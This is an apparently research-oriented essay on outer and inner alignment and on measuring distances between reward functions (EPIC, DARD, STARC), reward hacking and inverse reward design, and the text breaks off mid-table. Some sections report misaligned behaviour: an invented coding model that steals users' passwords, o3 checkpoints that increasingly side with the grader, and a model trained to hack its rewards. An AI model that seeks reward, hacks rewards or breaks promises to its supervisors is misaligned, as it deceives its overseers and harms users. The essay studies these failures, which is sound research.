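An invented case makes the definitions easier to compare. A company has an automatic checker that scores programs written in Python correctly but, because of a bug, gives full marks to every program written in Rust. The company uses the checker to train a coding model on Python tasks only. When users later ask for Rust, the model writes programs that work well but also send the users' passwords to a stranger. The right-hand column covers the case in which the company repaired the checker before training, so that it would catch the theft.

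| Definition | With the bug | With the bug repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: all optimal models are aligned in the decision process they will actually meet | Misaligned, because programs that steal passwords get full marks | Aligned |
| Wentworth: systems that do well in training do well in deployment | Misaligned, because good Python scores don't guarantee safe Rust | Misaligned, for the same reason |
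| Shah in 2020: the reward incentivises good behaviour on the training distribution | Aligned | Aligned |
| Hilton: an aligned policy gets the highest average reward in training | Aligned, if "aligned" refers to behaviour in training | Aligned, on the same reading |
| Ngo, first framing: the original reward scores the misbehaviour highly | Outer failure | Inner failure |
| Ngo, framing 1.5: incorrect training rewards caused the misbehaviour | Inner failure | Inner failure |

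The checker never ran on a Rust program during training, so with everything else equal, the company gets the same model either way. The two columns differ only under Hubinger's definition and Ngo's first framing. The verdict under Hubinger's definition would also change if no user ever asked for Rust.

Shah's and Hilton's verdicts are useful to engineers who want to know what went wrong in this run. The scores were all correct, so the engineers don't need to check them for mistakes, and the obvious remedy is to add Rust tasks. But if they add those tasks before fixing the bug, the checker will reward the thefts. To anticipate this, they need Hubinger's verdict, a warning about using the same reward on other data. That warning would also matter if the company used the checker to choose among several drafts for each user. Wentworth's verdict is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it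 doesn't identify which part to repair.

Hubinger has moved away from talking about optimal models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as ensuring models don't generalise in misaligned ways. By that standard, the Rust bug is an easy outer alignment problem, since a competent programmer could read the code and see the theft. The problem is hard when nobody can establish the right score, and he thought models at the time had not yet reached that point.

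### Rewards that nobody gave

A commenter on Shah's 2023 post made a sharper objection to classifying failures by hypothetical rewards. Often we do know what the reward would have been, because we can run the reward function or ask the human raters. But if the situation never came up in training, "this hypothetical reward has no causal influence on the final model", so it can't explain why the model misbehaves. Shah agreed that this was another reason to distrust the objective-based way of sorting failures.

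The commenter is right that the bug in the checker did not cause the thefts. But the bug could still do harm in the next training run, and a defender of Hubinger's definition could say that the definition was meant to judge the objective, not to explain a particular model.

Language models complicate the causal claim, because a model can have beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them in situations the grader has never scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact Python alternative to a loop, and an opposing authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership,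 that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy wrote list comprehensions minus the second copy's rate, so a model that sides with the grader has a large positive gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive checkpoints of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. In a separate check, the gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit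 promise to its supervisor.

So a reward that the model never received can still affect it if the model has learned about that reward some other way. A coding model that had read about the Rust bug might write worse Rust. A false rumour about a bug could have the same effect, and the documents in the experiment were in fact invented. The effect depends on the model's beliefs, which come from its data, and not on the value that the reward function would return.

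### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner argues that a reward function doesn't need to express the right goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he says that rewards act on a network by changing the computations inside it. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as those that recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. The robot need not come to want the button pressed. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. That reward doesn't match what the trainer ultimately wants, but it works as a step in the training.

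On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a reward function is aligned without mentioning data. The same reward function produces different updates depending on what the policy does and which situations it meets, and only those updates change the network. Turner notes that an engineer could overwrite the reward function's code after each update and restore it before the next one without changing the trained network.

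He also finds "infinite data" unclear in reinforcement learning, because a policy helps determine its own future data. For example, someone who always avoids the dentist will never find out what a visit is like. Two policies with the same reward function could therefore go on collecting different data indefinitely. He also does not think any physical reward can be outer aligned in the literal sense, since a capable enough system could always get a higher number by tampering with the device that produces it. That argument rules out every physical reward equally, so it doesn't help choose between them. Ngo puts tampering in a separate category.

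Turner thinks the rewards that matter most come early and midway through training. A superintelligent system could prevent further changes to itself by setting its learning rate to zero, so it would hardly matter how the reward function scored its plans. If so, designers wouldn't need to find a function that gives the right score in every conceivable situation. But one reader replied that the chisel picture makes alignment harder, because designers who can't specify a goal through the reward have less control over what the system ends up valuing.

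Turner had also argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce systems whose main aim is reward. The o3 results count against relying on that claim, although Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it as a means to something else. In 2025 Turner wrote that he had not appreciated how pretraining on text would let a language model think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts.

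Knowing both the reward and the training data may not be enough to tell which motives will result. According to Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training can strongly favour the behaviour of a model that pursues reward, a model with a collection of habits instilled by training, or a model with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment if their motives differ. For example, the password-stealing model could have had the same score on every Python task as a model that writes honest Rust.

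## Can two reward functions be compared without knowing the environment?

The buggy checker and the repaired one gave the same marks to every Python program and different marks to some Rust programs. Whether they count as nearly the same reward function depends on how we measure the distance between them. If a measure needed only the two functions, people could show that a proxy reward is close to the true reward, and approve the proxy, without knowing what data it would be applied to.

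Engineers usually test a proxy reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and checking how well the policy does by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a good proxy can fail the test if training goes badly, while a bad one can pass if its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the proxy ranks A first, C second and B last. The system goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

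### Why subtraction fails

The obvious alternative is to subtract one reward function from the other at every transition (a state, an action and the next state), square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This is called the L2 distance. Multiplying the thermostat's reward by 1,000 gives a reward function that is far from the original in L2 distance, but the best policy stays the same because every policy's return grows by the same factor. A reward of 0.001 for keeping the room near 70°F and a reward of −0.001 for the same thing are very close in L2 distance, but they favour opposite behaviour. For these reasons, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, reject the L2 distance. They compare reward functions by how they order policies, that is, by which of any two policies has the higher expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

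### Potential shaping

Multiplying by a positive number leaves the ordering of policies alone. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious change that does the same. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Engineers use it to speed up learning, for example by giving the thermostat some credit for a room that is getting warmer but is not yet warm. Over a whole run, the extra terms add up to

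[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the return of every run from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). A policy cannot affect its starting state, so the ordering of policies and the set of optimal policies stay the same.

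This cancellation works whichever states follow one another, so it doesn't depend on the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the 1999 result for any transition function and any distribution of starting states. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that for any addition to the reward other than potential shaping, there are some reward and dynamics for which none of the originally optimal policies remains optimal.

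### Changes that are harmless in only one environment

If the dynamics are known, more changes become harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define S′-redistribution as any change to the reward that preserves, for every state s and action a, the average of

R(s, a, S′), where S′ is the next state, drawn from the dynamics.

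Suppose switching on the heater at 65°F takes the room to 67°F or 69°F with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 in both cases, and another gives 2 for reaching 67°F and 0 for reaching 69°F. Both give 1 on average, so any given policy has the same expected return under both. With a stronger heater that reaches 69°F nine times out of ten, the averages are 1 and 0.2.

Transitions that cannot happen have no weight in these averages, so S′-redistribution can change their rewards arbitrarily. Suppose a hospital robot starts in a corridor and takes a single action. It can deliver its parcel (reward 10), wait (reward 0), or push the locked pharmacy door and stay in the corridor (reward 0). Reward functions A and B differ only on the transition from the corridor into the pharmacy, for which A gives −100 and B gives +100. As long as the door stays locked, every policy has the same return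 under A as under B.

Now suppose the lock wears out and a push opens the door with probability p, while both reward functions stay the same. Pushing is then worth −100p under A and +100p under B. At p = 0.01, pushing is worse than waiting under A and better than waiting under B, though delivering the parcel is still best under both. Once p exceeds 0.1, the best policy under B is to push the door.

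*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. The proof first shows that the orderings agree only if J₁ = aJ₂ + b for some positive a and some b, where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two reward functions. Multiplying the second reward function by a turns J₂ into aJ₂, and shaping the result with a potential of −b at the starting states and 0 elsewhere adds b. The two reward functions then give every policy the same expected return, and the proof shows that shaping and S′-redistribution account for any remaining difference between them.

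### EPIC: leaving the dynamics out

Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance between reward functions that would stay informative if the deployment environment had different dynamics. Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two steps.

1. Remove any shaping. Choose a distribution over states and another over actions. Draw states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second, and replace R with

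   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′). The average of R(s, A, S′) also contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average removes −Φ(s). The term with s′ removes γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes a leftover constant. All shaped versions of a reward function therefore have the same C(R).

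2. Choose a coverage distribution over transitions and compute the correlation ρ between C(R₁) and C(R₂) on it. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes no difference.

In one of the paper's examples, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy on a small grid as long as every move succeeds, so the rollout method would miss the difference between them if it were tested only under that condition. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes a longer route to avoid a heavy penalty. The EPIC distance between the two is 0.27 whether or not anyone tests them on a slippery floor.

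Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. If policies π₁ and π₂ are optimal for R₁ and R₂, then the loss from using π₂ when R₁ is the true reward is

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R₁‖₂ · EPIC(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ).

‖R₁‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least as large as the probability of every transition, at every time step, under both optimal policies. K therefore depends on the dynamics, because they help determine which transitions the optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K need not exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions, whatever the dynamics. But for a grid of 100 cells with four actions, that is 40,000, which makes the limit very loose.

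The choice of coverage also affected the measured distances. In one experiment, a simulated point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, using transitions collected by a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

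| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
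| Mirage, designed to fool the measure | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances changed by less than a factor of two and the ranking stayed the same. The ranking also predicted which rewards would train good policies in a second maze with the wall moved. A simpler method, which correlates the returns of whole episodes, was much more sensitive to the choice of data. By that method, the third reward in the table was 22 times as far from the true reward as the second on the random policy's data, but only about one and a half times as far on the expert's. Other scores that compare how rewards rank trajectories similarly depend on the choice of trajectories.

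Mirage is the exception. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where its reward is higher than at the real goal. The random policy rarely went there and the expert was even less likely to, so on their data Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards. The mixed policy often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal, so its data revealed the error. EPIC does not require data from a policy trained on the reward, but someone still has to choose transitions that include the places where the reward is wrong.

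The two rewards inferred from demonstrations had a related weakness. The policies that learned alongside them did nearly as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, those policies did badly. Their explanation is that these rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made, but not on those a policy makes early in training.

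### DARD: staying near possible transitions

The averages in EPIC's first step combine states freely, so they include transitions that no robot could make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward gives meaningless values for such transitions. For example, a home robot's reward model was never trained on examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so its score for teleporting is arbitrary.

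Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, draws next states from a model of the dynamics. It replaces R with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. It then uses the same correlation as EPIC. Most of these transitions can really happen. The last term is a compromise, because S″ follows s′ and may be impossible to reach from S′.

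Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while balls bounce around it. One of their rewards was equivalent to the true reward on feasible transitions and returned random noise on all others. On the random policy's data, its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.642 under EPIC, and a policy trained on it did well. In a second simulation, with a robot arm, a reward fitted to preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one fitted to reward values (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on it earned only 32.8, against 82.3 for the other. DARD ranked these two rewards correctly.

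Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without further information about the dynamics, one could justifiably regard two such rewards as different, so EPIC's 0.642 was not necessarily a mistake. If the dynamics changed so that the noisy transitions became possible, the noise would affect training. DARD relies on the dynamics staying roughly the same. This is plausible for a robot arm, since the laws of physics won't change between the laboratory and the factory, but less plausible for a lock on a hospital door. DARD also works poorly where all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, because it then picks up small errors in the reward model.

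Skalse and colleagues add in *STARC* that impossible transitions can affect even DARD. In their example, three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the system does, and two reward functions are zero on every transition that can occur. Every policy therefore gets zero reward under both, but if the functions differ on the impossible transitions, the DARD distance between them can still be above zero.

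### STARC: bounds on regret from both sides

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The calculation has three steps.

1. Replace R with a standard version, c(R), that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

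   c(R)(s, a, s′) = average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

   where S′ comes from the dynamics and V(s) is the expected return of π from state s. Here V serves as the potential, and averaging over S′ removes any redistribution.

2. Divide c(R) by its size, so that scale doesn't matter. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.

3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance d(R₁, R₂) is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. For the hospital robot, the distance is zero while the door is locked and positive once it can open.

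Skalse and colleagues prove two theorems about these distances. The first limits how bad things can get. For a given environment, there is a constant U such that, for any two reward functions and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

If R₁ is the true reward and R₂ is the proxy, the left side is the true reward lost by moving from π₁ to a policy that does at least as well on the proxy. The bracket is the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. If U is 2 and the distance is 0.01, optimising the proxy from any starting policy, however far, loses at most 2% of that gap.

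The second theorem runs the other way. There is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies has J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance therefore guarantees that at least one change of policy doesn't lower the proxy reward but substantially lowers the true reward. Any other distance for which both theorems hold must agree with STARC up to constant factors, so STARC can't be improved much. EPIC satisfies neither theorem. Its own limit on regret scales with the size of the true reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in true reward.

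These results have a geometrical explanation. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counted for less. This list is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the policy's return is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that transition. The dynamics determine which points policies can reach, and together these points form a solid shape with flat sides. For each reward function, there is a direction across the shape in which return rises fastest. The STARC distance between two reward functions is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between their directions. Someone who doesn't know the dynamics can't determine the shape, so they can't tell which parts of a reward function point along it.

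To see how much this matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they calculated the regret from optimising one reward when the other was the true one. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC when all three used the same formulas for size and distance. A different choice of formulas raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

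I find EPIC's 0.778 about as interesting as STARC's lead, since EPIC doesn't use the dynamics. But this is an average over random environments and random rewards, so it doesn't rule out a case like Mirage, in which the reward is wrong exactly where optimisation will lead.

STARC distances are also hard to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot arm, the true distance between a reward and its shaped version is 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.9. The estimate for an exactly opposite reward was about 1.7. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, but one that far from the true distance would be no use for calculating a limit on regret.

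### When no policy can exploit the difference

Perhaps a proxy doesn't need to match the true reward, so long as improving a policy by the proxy never makes it worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

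J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. By their main theorem, when all policies are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards order policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return. Geometrically, if two reward directions differ at all, some small step across the shape raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

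The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy omits the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 60%. Another cleans the attic with probability 50% and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but much lower on the true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

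The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition to the original theorem.)

Skalse, Howe and their co-authors conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend validating a trained policy before deployment. They also admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if they disagree only about a policy that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. Later researchers have used weaker definitions, including one based on whether training leaves the policy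 worse than the base policy it started from. The theorem holds in every environment, but which pairs are unhackable depends on the environment, so the hospital robot's A and B are unhackable only until the lock wears out.

### The right reward with the wrong dynamics

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares different dynamics instead, as when an engineer trains a policy in a simulator and then uses it in the real world. The paper proves that, over all policies, two sets of dynamics will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they order all policies identically or at least one makes all policies equal. So even with a perfect reward function, almost any error in the simulator will put some worse policy above a better one.

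Small reversals may not matter much. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the simulator's probabilities for the next state are never off by more than δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). The paper shows that no two policies can be reversed by more than ε in both the simulator and reality if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

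With ε = 1 and an error of one percentage point, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold raises H only to 101 steps. A reward that is safe to reuse for short tasks in a slightly different environment may therefore be unsafe for long ones.

### When most transitions are missing

In any large environment, all these distances have to be estimated from samples, which usually come from some policy. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid of 100 cells. EPIC's averages use all 10,000 pairs of starting cell and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. In a small simulation with eight states, EPIC's standard version of a reward should have been the same however the reward was shaped. It was the same when the sample included every transition, but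 its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds more averages to the first step. These are chosen so that the potentials cancel and the sample is likely to contain most of the transitions involved. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the error left by shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. Because these are upper limits, and assume that the sample contains nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics, they don't prove that SRRD is always more accurate.

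The experiments favour SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues took samples from pairs of equivalent rewards, whose correct distance is zero, on a larger grid. SRRD approached zero with far fewer transitions than the other methods. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that didn't correct for shaping. They also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward function had come from, across seven domains including the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24.

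The SRRD paper does not test SRRD against STARC. It objects that STARC requires the expected return of a policy from every state, which can take about as much computation as training a policy, and that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computation. Skalse and colleagues consider the computation small, because any fixed policy will do and it never has to be improved. Either way, even a distance that in theory needs no policy's data will in practice reflect the policy that collected the sample.

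### Language models, and a limit on any distance

In ordinary RLHF, the prompts take the place of the dynamics. Leaving the KL penalty aside, two reward models order all policies identically exactly when, for every prompt x that can occur,

r₂(x, y) = c · r₁(x, y) + f(x),

with the same positive c for all prompts. The bonus f(x) is what remains of potential shaping, since a policy cannot choose its prompts. With the KL penalty, multiplying by c is no longer harmless, because doubling every score changes the best policy as much as halving β does.

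This condition depends on which prompts occur but not on how common they are. A prompt that never occurs is like the locked door, and the two rewards can differ there by any amount. The buggy and repaired checkers are equivalent for a company whose users only ever ask for Python. If one user in a thousand asks for Rust, the checkers are not equivalent, and how much harm the bug does depends on that share, as it did with the faulty tests.

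Gleave and colleagues give a simple reason why no distance between reward functions can ignore the environment altogether. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever the system does, all policies have the same expected return, so optimising the wrong reward loses no true reward, however wrong it is. A distance computed without the dynamics therefore can't guarantee that a large value means a large loss. Skalse and colleagues describe versions of STARC that leave out the dynamics, with weaker guarantees. Two reward functions can thus be compared over all possible policies without data from any particular one. But somebody has to specify the environment before the comparison can establish both how much true reward a proxy might lose and that such a loss can actually happen.

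## Do hand-written rewards hold outside the environments they were written for?

People who write a reward function by hand usually have an environment in mind. An engineer who gives a thermostat one point for a warm room is thinking of certain rooms and a certain heater, and perhaps a certain learning algorithm. Some of these assumptions can influence the reward values without anyone noticing.

### The best reward for a limited learner

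Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals find food and play rewarding in themselves. In the same way, a designer can have one function F, called fitness, that scores a system's whole lifetime, and give the system a different function r to learn from step by step. A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the best reward function as

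r* = the r in R that maximises E_{E ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩} [ F(h) ].

A is the learner, including its algorithm and settings, and R is the set of reward functions it can use. P is a distribution of environments, and h is the history of one lifetime that A spends learning from r in an environment E drawn from P. To find r*, a designer would run the learner in many environments with each r in R, average the fitness, and keep the r with the highest average. The problem has no solution until someone specifies A and P.

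The best reward in R never does worse than rewarding fitness directly, because R includes that option. To see whether it can do better, Singh, Lewis and Barto built a simulation called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one point of fitness for each step it is not hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for a single step. Drinking adds no fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

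The experiment covered 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Rewarding food alone did very poorly. The best reward function also made being both hungry and thirsty slightly worse (by 0.04) than being only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalised thirst in this way, but the size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

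The thirst penalty helps because the learner is limited. With a reward for food alone, the agent gets no credit for a drink until it has also reached the food and eaten. An agent that could work out the best policy immediately would not need the penalty. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when agents are limited, a designer can benefit from giving them goals that differ from the designer's own.

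The best reward also changes with the environment. In a second simulation, the agent had to open boxes to get food. When the boxes held food throughout its life, the best reward function gave a hungry agent over 0.1 more reward at the moment a box opened than at other times. When the agent lived twice as long and food appeared only in the second half of its life, the difference was 0.04. In both cases, fitness was the amount of food eaten and the learning algorithm was the same.

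### A written reward as evidence

A robot might do better not to take a reward function literally outside the environments its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in those environments. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she leaves lava out of her reward function. On a map with lava, a robot that maximises her reward will drive straight through it.

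They tested the idea in a gridworld called Lavaland. The reward for a path is w · φ, where φ records how much of each terrain the path crosses and w holds a weight for each terrain. Alice writes the weights w̃, and the robot has to infer the weights w* that she really wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour on her training map M:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃).

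Here φ̃ is the average terrain count for a robot that follows w̃ on M, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written.

M contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or Z, and the robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's weight of zero. It does learn something from her weight for grass, because a different weight could have led to a different path on M.

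The robot then draws several sets of weights from these beliefs and picks the path whose worst score across those sets is highest. Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, going round the lava takes four extra steps, and the robot draws lava weights of −5, 0 and 5. Their average is 0, so a robot that planned with the average would cross the lava. The cautious robot goes round because the extra steps subtract only 0.4, while crossing could subtract 5.

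If Alice had forgotten a pot of gold instead of lava, the calculation would be the same, and the robot would go around the gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that robots use their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

On test maps where 5% of the cells were lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Caution also worked without a lava sensor, when the robot saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to those numbers. It worked much less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

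Inverse reward design needs both the reward function and M, so whoever supplies the reward must also describe the environment it was meant for. The method also assumes that the author got the reward roughly right for that environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later extension, explicitly states the assumption that the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment.

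### Thirty experts and a small grid

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on whether people can write a reward that works across variations of one environment. Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, each had an hour to train an agent for a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. They chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could train as many agents as time allowed, and the ten participants whose agents ate most would earn a $10 bonus. The positions of the food and water changed with every new agent, and the reward had to work wherever they were.

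Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether an agent following it ate as often as one following the best policy for the plain task. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible.

One expert wrote a reward function that gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. When the food was three steps from the water, the best policy was to go and eat. When the food was nine steps away, the agent had about a 61% chance of getting thirsty again on the way, so the best policy was to stay by the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 at every step.

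Of the experts, 83% chose values by asking how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. This helps to explain why their reward functions didn't work from one layout to another. The time an agent spends in each state depends on the distances, so a sensible ranking of the states that gives the right policy in one layout can give the wrong one in another.

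Booth and colleagues take these failures as support for inverse reward design, because they show that a written reward is better treated as evidence than as a specification. But the failures are also a problem for the method. If the experts were thinking of all the layouts, as instructed, more than half of them violated its central assumption. If they were thinking only of the few layouts they had seen, the assumption may hold, but the robot would need to know which layouts those were.

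The rewards were also sensitive to the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the experts' reward functions with three standard algorithms, DDQN, PPO and A2C. Of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that passed in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward function that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of the three algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. The test is rather easy to fail, since it gives each discarded reward function three chances to do better and leaves out the algorithm the expert had chosen.

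A larger experiment without human participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents, which use a simpler algorithm, on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how often the agents ate, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.11 when they changed the learning rate and between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor γ. For 107 of the experts' reward functions across four algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

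Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score was an average of only ten runs. Changing γ also changes which policy is best, so low agreement when γ changes is less surprising. But much longer tests of individual reward functions confirmed that the differences could be very large. The table lists some of the reward functions from this work, where "fed" means not hungry.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Result |
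|---|---|---|---|---|---|
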